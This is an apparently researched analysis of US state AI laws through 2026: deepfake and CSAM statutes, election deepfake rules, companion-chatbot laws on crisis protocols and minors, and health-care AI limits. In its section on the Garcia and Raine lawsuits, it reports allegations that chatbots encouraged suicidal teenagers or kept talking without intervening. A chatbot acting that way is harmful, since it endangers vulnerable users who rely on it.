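Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which the advocacy group last updated on 21 October, shows that Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont enacted their first political deepfake laws in 2026. That brings the total to 32 states. The count includes Hawaii, whose law a court has struck down, but not Massachusetts, whose law lapsed in February 2025 after about three months. The tracker's total before 2026 was 27, one fewer than Ballotpedia's. New Jersey may explain the difference, because WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists the state's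 general deepfake law of 2025 among the political statutes and Public Citizen does not.

Ballotpedia leaves out laws introduced before 2019, but its mid-year report notes that states have been extending their child pornography statutes to "computer-generated" images since the 1990s. This is consistent with the Yomiuri having counted an older Missouri law.

### AI-generated images of children

By August 2026, 46 states had made AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM a crime, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), a staff memorandum for a committee on AI. The memorandum also reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 1.5 million tips about such material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The tips include failed attempts to generate images, so they don't measure how many images exist, but the increase helps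 explain why legislatures acted so quickly.

To prove these offences, the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone suffered harm or that the defendant meant to cause any. Consent is no defence, because a child cannot give it. In North Dakota, knowingly possessing the material is a felony, and a more serious one if the person has 20 or more images or if the child appears to be under 12.

Defining the child is the difficult part of these laws, and states differ on how real the child has to be. The US Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography in 1982 because making it harms real children. In 2002 it struck down parts of a federal ban on wholly virtual images, which need no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower definition, covering images that viewers could not tell from real ones, and a separate ban on obscene virtual images. State legislatures have drawn on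 both the rulings and the federal law.

Colorado requires an "identifiable child", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-288* (2025) defines as a person who was under 18 when someone captured or altered the image, and who is recognisable by a face, a birthmark or some other feature. The prosecutor does not have to prove who the child is, and defendants cannot argue in their defence that they did not know a computer had made the picture. The new clause does not cover a realistic picture of a child who has never existed.

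An Arkansas bill, probably the HB 1877 that became law in 2025, extends the offence to a computer-generated image "indistinguishable from the image of a child", even if no real child was involved. The Arkansas General Assembly defined "indistinguishable" by what an ordinary viewer would think, so a cartoon would presumably not count. North Dakota's statute has had much the same effect since 2025, because its definition of "minor" now includes a computer-generated representation of one. Alaska's HB 47, which failed, relied on obscenity instead.

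These differences matter mainly for wholly synthetic images, which generative AI has made easy to produce, and hardly at all for altered photographs of real children. A count of 46 states does not distinguish laws that cover wholly synthetic images from laws that don't.

### Intimate images of adults

An image of an adult is illegal if the person shown did not consent. The Arkansas law that the Yomiuri cited is probably Act 827 of 2025, which began as the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1529* (2025). The law firm Mitchell Williams says the act creates a new crime of creating or distributing deepfake material that shows an identifiable person nude or engaged in sexual conduct. According to *Arkansas House Bill HB1529* (2025), a page from the legislative tracking service LegiPlex, a first offence is a Class A misdemeanor and a later one is a Class D felony. The act also allows a civil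 claim.

Because the Arkansas law covers "creating" a sexual deepfake, someone there who makes one of a neighbour and shows it to nobody may already have committed the crime. Colorado's SB 25-288 punishes only disclosing a deepfake or threatening to disclose it.

Colorado's criminal offence applies to adults who disclose, or threaten to disclose, an intimate image or deepfake without the consent of the person in it. The prosecutor must also prove either that the defendant meant to harass, intimidate or coerce the person, or that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person expected the image to stay private. In deepfake cases, prosecutors will probably rely on the intent to harass, because it is not obvious how a person could expect privacy for an image that someone else fabricated.

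Finally, the disclosure or threat must have caused physical, emotional or reputational harm. The older version of the offence required "serious emotional distress", so the 2025 act made harm easier to prove. The offence is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $10,000. It becomes a felony if the disclosure put the victim or the victim's family in imminent danger and the defendant knew or should have known of the danger.

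The same act created a civil claim with unusually generous terms for the victim. The person in the deepfake can sue anyone who disclosed it while knowing or recklessly ignoring that the person was identifiable, had not consented and would suffer severe distress. Consent counts only if it is in a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the deepfake, names the platforms where it will appear and states how long it will stay there. A successful plaintiff receives whatever the defendant earned from the image, the greater of actual damages or $150,000, legal costs and possibly punitive damages. The plaintiff can also sue under a pseudonym.

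A label saying the image is fake does not help the defendant in either kind of case. The harm comes from exposure as well as deception, and a label does little to reduce the exposure. The civil claim has exceptions for satire, reports to the police and matters of public concern, but an image is not a matter of public concern merely because the victim is a public figure. The public concern exception also fails if the plaintiff shows that the defendant shared the image for sexual gratification, humiliation or money.

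Colorado's act exempts "the provider of technology used in the creation" of a deepfake, so a civil claim against the company whose software made the image cannot succeed. The act also exempts websites for what their users post, so the person who faces a penalty is almost always a user.

Other states have extended existing laws. The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1462* (2025) amends the offence of intentionally disclosing intimate images to cover computer-generated ones. The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1370* had gone further in 2023, creating a crime and a civil claim for sexual deepfakes and a crime for election deepfakes. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, an analysis based on a tracker of state bills, finds that most states extended older laws on harassment or "revenge pornography", and that victims seeking damages face inconsistent standards. The tracker has serious gaps. It contains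 no deepfake bills from Indiana, Maine or Michigan, although Public Citizen lists enacted laws in all three. But the pattern CAID describes fits the statutes above.

The number of states that protect both children and adults is also uncertain. Ballotpedia's July 2025 report gives 33 states with laws on both kinds of image, and its page for January 2026 gives 18. States rarely repeal such laws, so the lower figure is probably left over from an earlier edition.

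### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law on intimate images published without consent, covers both real images and "digital forgeries". The North Dakota Legislature counts seven offences in the act, some of which cover threats to publish. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors have less to prove and the maximum penalties are higher.

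This adds little to the criminal law for a resident of Colorado, but much more for someone in a state such as Ohio, which has no deepfake statute of its own. It does not cover the private creation of a deepfake, which is left to states like Arkansas, and it covers election deepfakes and scams only if the image is intimate.

The act's larger contribution is the duty it places on platforms. It gave websites and apps that mainly carry users' material, or that regularly host intimate images published without consent, until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images when the victim notifies them. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

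A state would have trouble imposing the same duty, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields platforms from civil liability for what others post. A federal court struck down a California law on election deepfakes for this reason in 2025. Congress, however, can make exceptions to its own statutes. Quick removal may help a victim more than a conviction, since the damage grows with every copy. But Colorado's $150,000 comes from state law, and the federal act leaves enforcement to prosecutors and the Commission.

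### Fraud and the use of a likeness

Legislatures have done less about deepfakes that are neither sexual nor political. Fraud and the misuse of a person's likeness were not among the three most common subjects of deepfake laws enacted in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia, and the third most common subject had only eight laws. One reason may be that a scammer who clones a voice to steal money already commits fraud under older statutes. CAID suggests another reason is that bills that target a narrow harm and follow a familiar legal model pass more often than broad ones.

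Arkansas's Act 159, for example, lets people sue anyone who uses an AI copy of their voice or likeness for commercial purposes without permission, according to Recording Law's summary. The act is part of the law of publicity rights, which treats a person's identity as a kind of property. The plaintiff has to show commercial use and a lack of consent, whether or not the content is sexual.

Act 159 and Act 827 leave a wide gap between them. Someone who makes a fake video of an Arkansas teacher using a racial slur and posts it for no commercial gain has broken neither law, though the teacher could try to sue for defamation. New Jersey avoided this gap with a 2025 law that sets criminal penalties for producing or distributing deepfakes, apparently without limiting them to one kind of content. Utah amended its law on the abuse of personal identity the same year to cover impersonation by AI.

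### Election deepfakes

Most state laws on election deepfakes allow them if they are labelled. According to WashU Law, many apply only in the 60 to 120 days before an election. Ballotpedia found that 18 of the 28 states with political deepfake laws in July 2025 had time limits, and that only three banned even labelled deepfakes before an election.

The Alabama Legislature's *HB172* (2024), the Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) and Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* are all short enough to compare line by line.

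| | Alabama | Montana | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ban applies | 90 days before an election | Within 60 days of the start of voting | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts |
| Who can break it | Anyone who distributes the deepfake | Those who pay for or sponsor it | Anyone who disseminates it |
| What they must know | That it is false | That it is a deepfake, or they should have known | That it is a deepfake, or they ignored the risk |
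| Purpose | To harm a candidate and to change votes by deception | To injure a reputation or deceive a voter | To injure a candidate or influence the result |
| Effect of a label | Lawful | Lawful, if in the state's wording | None |
| First violation | Class A misdemeanor | Civil penalty | Up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |

Alabama's offence is the hardest to prove because prosecutors must show that both purposes were present and that both results were reasonably likely. A fake video that only a dozen people were going to see would probably fail that test, even if whoever made it was malicious. The law's definition of a "creator" excludes the developers of AI tools. The attorney general, the person in the video, an injured candidate or a group that represents voters can also ask a court for a permanent injunction.

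Montana's law covers fewer people but requires less knowledge. A committee that buys a video from a consultant and never asks how it was made could be liable because it "should have known" the video was a deepfake. In their *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Monforton and Schulman, lawyers for a political committee challenging the law, call this mere negligence and contrast it with California's requirement of malice and Hawaii's of recklessness. They are right about the wording, but Montana law defines a deepfake as something that depicts a candidate with intent to injure or deceive, so an innocent mistake by everyone involved would not be enough for liability.

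The brief also claims that a candidate can collect up to $10,000 without proving any loss. The statute does allow an injunction and legal fees without proof of damage, but it allows punitive damages of up to $10,000, along with compensation for the actual loss, only "when alleged and proved".

The lawyers' other complaint, that Montana's act doesn't define who its ban covers, is stronger. The ban applies to people and groups "working in an official election capacity", which could mean candidates and registered committees, or anyone who buys an advertisement about an election.

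Montana's penalties rise with each complaint that the state's Commissioner of Political Practices upholds. The first leads to a civil penalty, the second to a misdemeanor prosecution with up to six months in jail, and the third to a felony prosecution with up to two years in prison. Minnesota also punishes repeat offenders more heavily, with up to five years in prison for a second offense within five years. Its most unusual penalty is that convicted candidates forfeit their nomination or office.

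### Labels and satire

The label differs from state to state. Alabama offers a sample sentence but accepts any wording that tells viewers that someone manipulated the media and that the events did not happen. It also requires the label to stay on screen throughout a video and to cite the original if the deepfake began as a real recording. Montana prescribes the label's exact words, its minimum height on a television screen, and a minimum length of eight seconds in audio. Montana's sentence would probably satisfy Alabama's law, but a campaign that used Alabama's sample sentence in Montana would break Montana's rule.

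In Minnesota, a disclaimer would not make a deepfake video lawful. WashU Law reads the ban as applying with or without disclosure, and the statute does not mention labels, which supports that reading. A defendant could still argue that a viewer who reads "this is fake" is not deceived, so the video falls outside the definition, which covers only material realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. The video is lawful if the person in it consents.

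States also treat satire differently, and Montana exempts it outright. Gallus (2026), in *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*, applied that exemption to AI-made mailers from the committee that was suing the state. The mailers showed candidates with oversized pronoun buttons and with money pouring from a petrol pump. Gallus, the commissioner responsible for complaints under the law, found the images humorous or outlandish enough to count as satire and decided to dismiss all three complaints.

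These cases were easy because nobody would mistake a pump dispensing dollar bills for a news photograph. Yet the first complaint had been open since 28 April when Gallus gave this answer on 20 August. A campaign cannot easily wait that long to find out whether its joke is legal.

Alabama exempts satire only if it relies on a human impersonator and not on technology, so almost nothing made with AI qualifies. The law still wouldn't cover an obvious joke, because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Minnesota's statute has no exception for satire.

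### One video in three states

Suppose that on 20 August 2026, 75 days before the general election, someone posts a realistic AI-made video in which a candidate for governor admits to taking bribes. The candidate never said it and did not agree to the video. The person who posts it knows this, wants the candidate to lose, and adds no label.

This is a crime in Alabama because the post falls within the 90 days, and the poster knows the video is false and wants to change votes by deceiving people. A defence lawyer could dispute only whether the video was likely to have that effect, which would depend on the size of its audience.

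The Montana Legislature's *SB 360* (2025), which defines the terms of the state's election law, limits an "election communication" on the internet to paid placement. An "electioneering communication" must also be paid. An ordinary post on a personal account is therefore neither, no matter how many people watch it.

If a committee pays to promote the video, the date matters. The Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) starts the ban 60 days before "the initiation of voting". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from the challengers' side, describes the rule the same way. A paid video 75 days before election day is therefore covered if voting starts at least 15 days before election day, which it probably does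 with absentee ballots. The Korean summary of the Yomiuri article has the ban starting 60 days before the vote, which would leave that video out.

In Minnesota, the person who posts the video in August is probably safe. The legislature rewrote the time limits in 2024, as State and Federal Communications reported in *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024). For a general election, the ban now begins with absentee voting, which is unlikely to start 75 days ahead. However, the ban would cover the video if a party convention fell within the next 90 days. The statute also gives a start for each absentee period but no end, so a prosecutor could argue that the period before the summer primary had never closed. That argument would probably fail because courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly.

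The results change if the person posting the deepfake pays, adds a label or waits until October. The table is based on the assumptions that absentee voting in Minnesota is under way 30 days before the election and that the label meets each state's rules.

| The same video | Alabama | Montana | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, no label, 75 days before | Crime | Not covered | Probably not covered |
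| Paid, no label, 75 days before | Crime | Probably a violation | Probably not covered |
| Paid, with label, 75 days before | Lawful | Lawful | Probably not covered |
| Paid, with label, 30 days before | Lawful | Lawful | Crime |
| Unpaid, no label, 30 days before | Crime | Not covered | Crime |

These results cover only the texts of the laws. Minnesota's law faces a First Amendment challenge. O'Neil (2026) reported in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* that in September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law against the committee behind the mailers and the committee's founder, a former legislator.

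## What the chatbot laws say about suicide and minors

The chatbot laws put duties on the companies that run chatbots, unlike most deepfake laws, which punish people who misuse an AI tool. The Yomiuri gave "suicide inducement" by chatbots as one reason the states had begun to regulate AI. The phrase refers to lawsuits in which families allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user or continued the conversation without intervening. The two best-known suits are *Garcia v. Character.AI* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, and neither has produced a verdict.

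### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Character.AI is a start-up that lets customers talk with chatbots playing characters, most of them created by other users. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and Garcia alleged that his long, intimate exchanges with the chatbots caused his death, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

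On 7 January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the federal court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the companies were settling similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court papers did not disclose the terms. In October Dupré described Garcia's suit as settled, so the parties probably never reopened it. No judge or jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to Setzer's death.

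Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", and the company plans to keep running while it looks for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Anyone with an unpaid claim against it will probably have to wait with its other creditors, so a right to sue the company is worth less.

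The Raine case is still open. Adam Raine was a teenager from Orange County, California, who used ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that on the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post about how it hoped to improve its safeguards, such as by making emergency services easier to reach.

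At the end of January 2026, a judge combined the case with a dozen others for joint handling, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists suits first filed in Los Angeles and San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years, according to Swift's report on the hearing, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the court was still appointing lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

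The number had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's son, Mathias Habib, was 15. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

The two cases involve different kinds of product. Character.AI offered companionship, while OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. Most state laws cover only "companion" chatbots, so whether they apply to ChatGPT depends on how they define the word.

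### Who the two model laws cover

New York enacted its companion law on 9 May 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect on 5 November. California enacted SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill passed the state Senate 33–3 and the Assembly 59–1, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

New York's definition, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces, covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these requirements with "and", so a chatbot that never asks unprompted emotional questions appears to fall outside the law. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed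 and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

California's SB 243 covers chatbots based on what they can do. According to the text on LegiScan, it applies to any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Business and productivity tools are exempt only if people use them for nothing else.

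Character.AI's chatbots probably meet both definitions. ChatGPT probably meets California's, because some of its users treat it as a companion. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it designs and markets ChatGPT mainly as a work tool. If that argument succeeded, New York's law would not cover ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

California also exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-operated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. The legislature added these two exemptions while considering the bill, and it also replaced outside audits with reports by the companies. The bill lost some of its support because of these changes, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, attributes the changes to requests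 from industry.

### What the two laws require

New York has a stronger requirement than California to disclose that the user is talking to AI. The company that provides the chatbot must notify every user at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. In California, the company must notify adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

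New York and California both forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. New York requires the operator to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such expressions by users. California requires a protocol "for preventing the production" of suicide and self-harm content by the chatbot, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

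That difference matters for allegations like Garcia's. In New York, a chatbot that displayed a hotline number and then went back to encouraging the user would have provided the referral, and the state would have to argue that this was not a reasonable effort to address the danger. In California, the same exchange would be evidence that the company had no proper protocol. But California requires companies to maintain a protocol, and it is uncertain whether one harmful answer breaks the law if the protocol usually works.

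Neither law expressly requires a company to cut off conversations about self-harm, which the Raines complain that the company in their case could have done and did not. Nor does either law expressly require a company to tell a parent or bring in a human.

California's SB 243 has special rules for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The law does not require anyone to check a user's age, so a teenager who enters a false birth date may lose the extra protection.

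New York's 2025 law treats minors and adults alike. A later State Senate bill proposed a separate article banning companion features unsafe for minors.

From 1 July 2027, California, unlike New York, will require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the companies' protocols, without identifying any user. They won't include the number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts but got no referral, so a low referral count could mean either few crises or poor detection.

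California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. It also preserves all claims under other laws, so a family there could bring a wrongful death suit like the Raines' alongside a claim under SB 243. Only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

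### Maine, Utah, New Hampshire and the sixth state

Three other states on the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 list have narrower laws. Maine's LD 1727 bars businesses from letting AI mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person, unless the business gives clear notice. The law does not address suicide.

Utah's HB 452 covers only mental health chatbots. Their suppliers may not sell or share health information that identifies a user, or advertise products in a conversation without saying so. A supplier that keeps proper records and has a detailed safety policy can cite both as a defence in court. Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, two days before New York enacted its chatbot law, although JCOTS calls New York's the first specific to chatbots.

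New Hampshire's child endangerment law, HB 143, comes closest to a ban on suicide inducement. It applies to chatbot providers whose systems "knowingly" facilitate, encourage or recommend self-harm, and it lets the people affected sue. Showing a hotline message would not by itself satisfy the law, because the law prohibits the encouragement itself. Violations are hard to prove, since a company can usually say that it did not know what its chatbot was telling a particular child.

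Texas is most likely the sixth state in the Yomiuri's count of chatbot rules. Its HB 149 restricts developing and deploying AI systems for purposes that include encouraging physical harm. The law applies to AI in general, which would explain why the Future of Privacy Forum does not list it under chatbots. But kimjc00's summary names only California, and Illinois and Nevada are also possible, since both restricted AI therapy in 2025.

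### The laws of 2026

Many more states acted in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 states with companion laws in the first half of the year, and Brennen counted 14 new laws by 1 July. JCOTS counted 16 by the end of July, but it describes them as bills in one place and states in another.

Part of the difference comes from when the counts were made. When MultiState published its count, Hawaii's legislature had sent a companion-chatbot bill to the governor, who could have signed it in time for JCOTS's count. (Arizona's governor had just vetoed one.) The rest probably comes from definitions. MultiState counted companion-chatbot laws, Brennen counted "companion-chatbot or similar laws", and JCOTS counted chatbot laws of any kind, only ten of which had specific provisions for minors.

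MultiState's figure of 12 is doubtful as a count of new laws. MultiState names only eleven states, and two of them are California and New York, whose reminder rules match their 2025 statutes. That leaves nine states with a new law: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Democrats control five of these and Republicans four. Of Brennen's 14 states, Democrats control six and Republicans eight, so most of the states missing from MultiState's list should be Republican.

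Tennessee is a likely example. WashU Law lists its HB 1580, on mental health and AI, among the safety statutes, but MultiState doesn't name it. The best estimate is that nine or ten more states passed companion chatbot laws with a crisis protocol in the first half of 2026. That brings the number of states with chatbot rules to at least 15, including the six the Yomiuri counted.

Seven of the nine states modelled their laws on California's SB 243, according to JCOTS, and all of them require a crisis protocol, as California does. Georgia's and Washington's protocols also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats to other people. Most of the states added rules for minors that SB 243 lacked, such as limits on romantic conversation, emotional manipulation and claims by the chatbot to be human or sentient.

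The laws differ most clearly in how often the chatbot must remind users that it is AI. The table combines MultiState's summary with dates from WashU Law and the Future of Privacy Forum.

| State | In force from | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | None at fixed intervals | Every three hours |
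| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | None at fixed intervals | Every three hours |
| Idaho, S 1297 | 1 July 2027 | None at fixed intervals | Every three hours |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | 1 July 2027 | None at fixed intervals | Every three hours |

Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island chose the same intervals as New York, and Connecticut chose the same ones as Washington. MultiState's map has one more category, hourly reminders for minors only, and its unnamed twelfth state may belong there.

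California's three-hour interval between break reminders is so long that a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would never see one. In Washington, the same teenager would see a reminder every night. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require a permanent on-screen notice and a break reminder every two hours for all users.

Washington's, Oregon's, Idaho's and Nebraska's laws were not yet in force in early December 2026. Tennessee's has been since 1 July.

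California also strengthened its own rules. A bill by Senator Steve Padilla to reinforce SB 243, which he also wrote, was in committee on 13 January 2026, less than two weeks after the original took effect (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). On 10 September, Governor Newsom signed child safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Adam Raine's mother held his photograph at an event on the laws that day (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

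One of the signed bills was probably SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Assembly on 31 August and would amend the section of SB 243 that contains the crisis protocol and the rules for minors.

### Age checks and parental controls

Democrats controlled both states that passed companion laws in 2025. A year later such laws had support from both parties, perhaps because Trump's executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The parties still disagree about how to protect minors. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

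The disagreement affects how the laws work, because applying rules for minors requires a way to identify them. MultiState describes three approaches. Some states require companies to verify or estimate users' ages. Others apply the rules when a company knows, or should reasonably believe, that a user is a minor. A third group applies certain protections to everyone, so those protections don't require age checks.

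California's original standard of actual knowledge is the least demanding for companies, and it gives them an incentive not to find out how old their users are. A standard of reasonable belief removes some of that incentive, since a company could hardly ignore signs of a user's age, such as repeated mentions of ninth-grade homework.

### A 15-year-old in three states

Suppose a 15-year-old has been talking to a companion chatbot for an hour and writes about wanting to die. The company knows the user's age, and the chatbot meets every state's definition of a companion.

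Under California's SB 243, as the governor signed it in 2025, the company must refer the user to a crisis service, and its protocol must be designed to keep the chatbot from replying with suicide or self-harm content. The company must already have told the user that the chatbot is AI. A break reminder is not due for another two hours. The referral will count toward the company's annual total. If the company sent no referral and the user came to harm, the user or the family could sue. The 2026 changes may have added to these rules.

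In New York, the company that runs the chatbot must make reasonable efforts to detect a user's message about suicide and must then refer the user to the 988 crisis hotline or a similar service. The user should already have seen that day's notice that the chatbot is not human. These rules apply to users of any age. If the company does nothing, the user cannot sue under the state's AI companion law and has to rely on the attorney general to enforce it.

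Washington's law will apply from 1 January 2027. As in California and New York, the company will have to make reasonable efforts to refer the user to crisis resources. It will also have to remind the user that the chatbot is AI, because the user is a minor and an hour has passed. California and New York would not require that reminder for another two hours.

If the 15-year-old had claimed to be 19, the company would still have to give the crisis referral in all three states. California's rules for minors would no longer apply, unless the company knew the user's real age from another source. New York's duties would stay the same.

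The referral is therefore the most dependable part of these laws. Whether chatbots actually provide it is a matter for tests of the products.

### Objections and replies

Age verification raises a privacy problem because a company that must keep minors away from certain features has to learn every user's age, which can mean collecting identity documents or analysing behaviour. JCOTS warns that such laws may lead companies to gather more data on the minors the laws are meant to protect. One alternative, close to what JCOTS recommends, is to make the safest settings the default for everyone and require an account to change them. This would be slightly less convenient for adults, but nobody would have to upload a driving licence. However, a teenager could still get around the age limit by opening an account under a false age.

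The free speech objection is that a chatbot's answers may count as speech under the First Amendment, and that users may have a right to receive them even if the chatbot has no rights of its own. The objection is serious for rules on content, such as California's requirement to prevent self-harm material or other states' limits on romantic conversation. It has less force against a required hotline message or a notice that the chatbot is AI, because these don't restrict the rest of the conversation. JCOTS advises legislatures to regulate design features, such as memory and techniques that prolong a conversation, instead of particular topics. In August 2026, JCOTS thought it was too early to tell whether anyone would challenge the chatbot laws on these grounds.

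Other critics doubt that the evidence justifies the laws. JCOTS concedes that little research so far connects particular design features to harm across the population, and that studies of minors are scarce. But it argues that the worst individual cases are grave enough to act on, and that voluntary promises by social media companies did not work. It also points out that companies hold most of the relevant data, so requiring them to report it would help settle the question. California's reports will help only partly because they leave out some information.

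Both sides criticize the definition of "companion." JCOTS sees no useful difference between a chatbot sold as a companion and a general-purpose one that people use as a companion, since both use the same technology and can cause the same harm. It fears that long lists of exemptions will leave the largest providers outside the laws. The allegations against OpenAI support this view because they concern a general-purpose product.

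A broad definition can cover too many chatbots, which was the objection to California's AB 1064 in 2025. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conduct, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it because he said it might amount to a total ban for minors. The objection has some basis, because almost any chatbot that talks freely could foreseeably say something harmful once. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses.

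JCOTS proposes avoiding the problem of definition with a law that covers every chatbot, then exempts those whose makers can demonstrate adequate safeguards and those with built-in limits, such as a three-hour cap on continuous use or no memory between conversations. A homework helper without memory would be exempt. ChatGPT would be covered unless its maker demonstrated adequate safeguards or added such limits.

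## What the laws say about health care, government use and penalties

The Yomiuri counted ten states that forbid AI to pose as a doctor. Some states restrict AI therapy, which is close to what a chatbot does when it comforts a depressed user. Other health care laws stop insurers from leaving treatment decisions to software.

### Titles, therapy and insurance

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's AB 489 lets regulators act against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that is presented as a licensed or certified health professional. Companies can still offer health advice through a chatbot that isn't presented this way. The Forum's chart gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, which may be an error, since California's chatbot law from the same autumn took effect a year earlier.

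Illinois and Nevada restrict the service as well as the title. Illinois's HB 1806 bans offering or advertising AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with exemptions for religious counselling, peer support and educational resources. Nevada's AB 406 bars AI providers from claiming that a system can give professional mental health care and from making available a system designed specifically to give it. A company that sells an app for treating depression and tells every user that the app is software and has no licence would probably comply with AB 489, but it would break the law in Illinois and Nevada.

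Nevada's ban on making AI systems available covers only those designed for mental health care, so it probably doesn't apply to a general assistant like ChatGPT, even if a user treats it as a therapist.

Both states also limit how professionals may use AI. Therapists in Illinois may use it for support tasks such as preparing client records, but according to the Forum, they must give written notice and get the client's consent to use it for more than that. In Nevada, licensed providers may use AI for administration but not to deliver care, and public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's job. Texas is more permissive. Its SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it.

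*Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* describes a state law that prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input. Neither a title law nor a therapy ban would help a patient whose insurer refused to pay for an operation on an algorithm's advice. How well the insurer law protects patients depends largely on what counts as input, since a doctor could approve a long list of refusals in a few minutes.

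### A review of mental health bills

In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues looked for every state bill that could affect AI in mental health care. On 19 May 2025 they searched LegiScan, a legislative database, for bills introduced since January 2022 that combined a term for AI with a term such as "mental" or "health care". The search returned 793 bills from the 50 states. One of four authors screened each bill, and a legally trained author then checked it. They removed 523 bills as irrelevant, 124 as duplicates or superseded versions, and three more during coding. Of the remaining 143 bills, 11 states had enacted 20.

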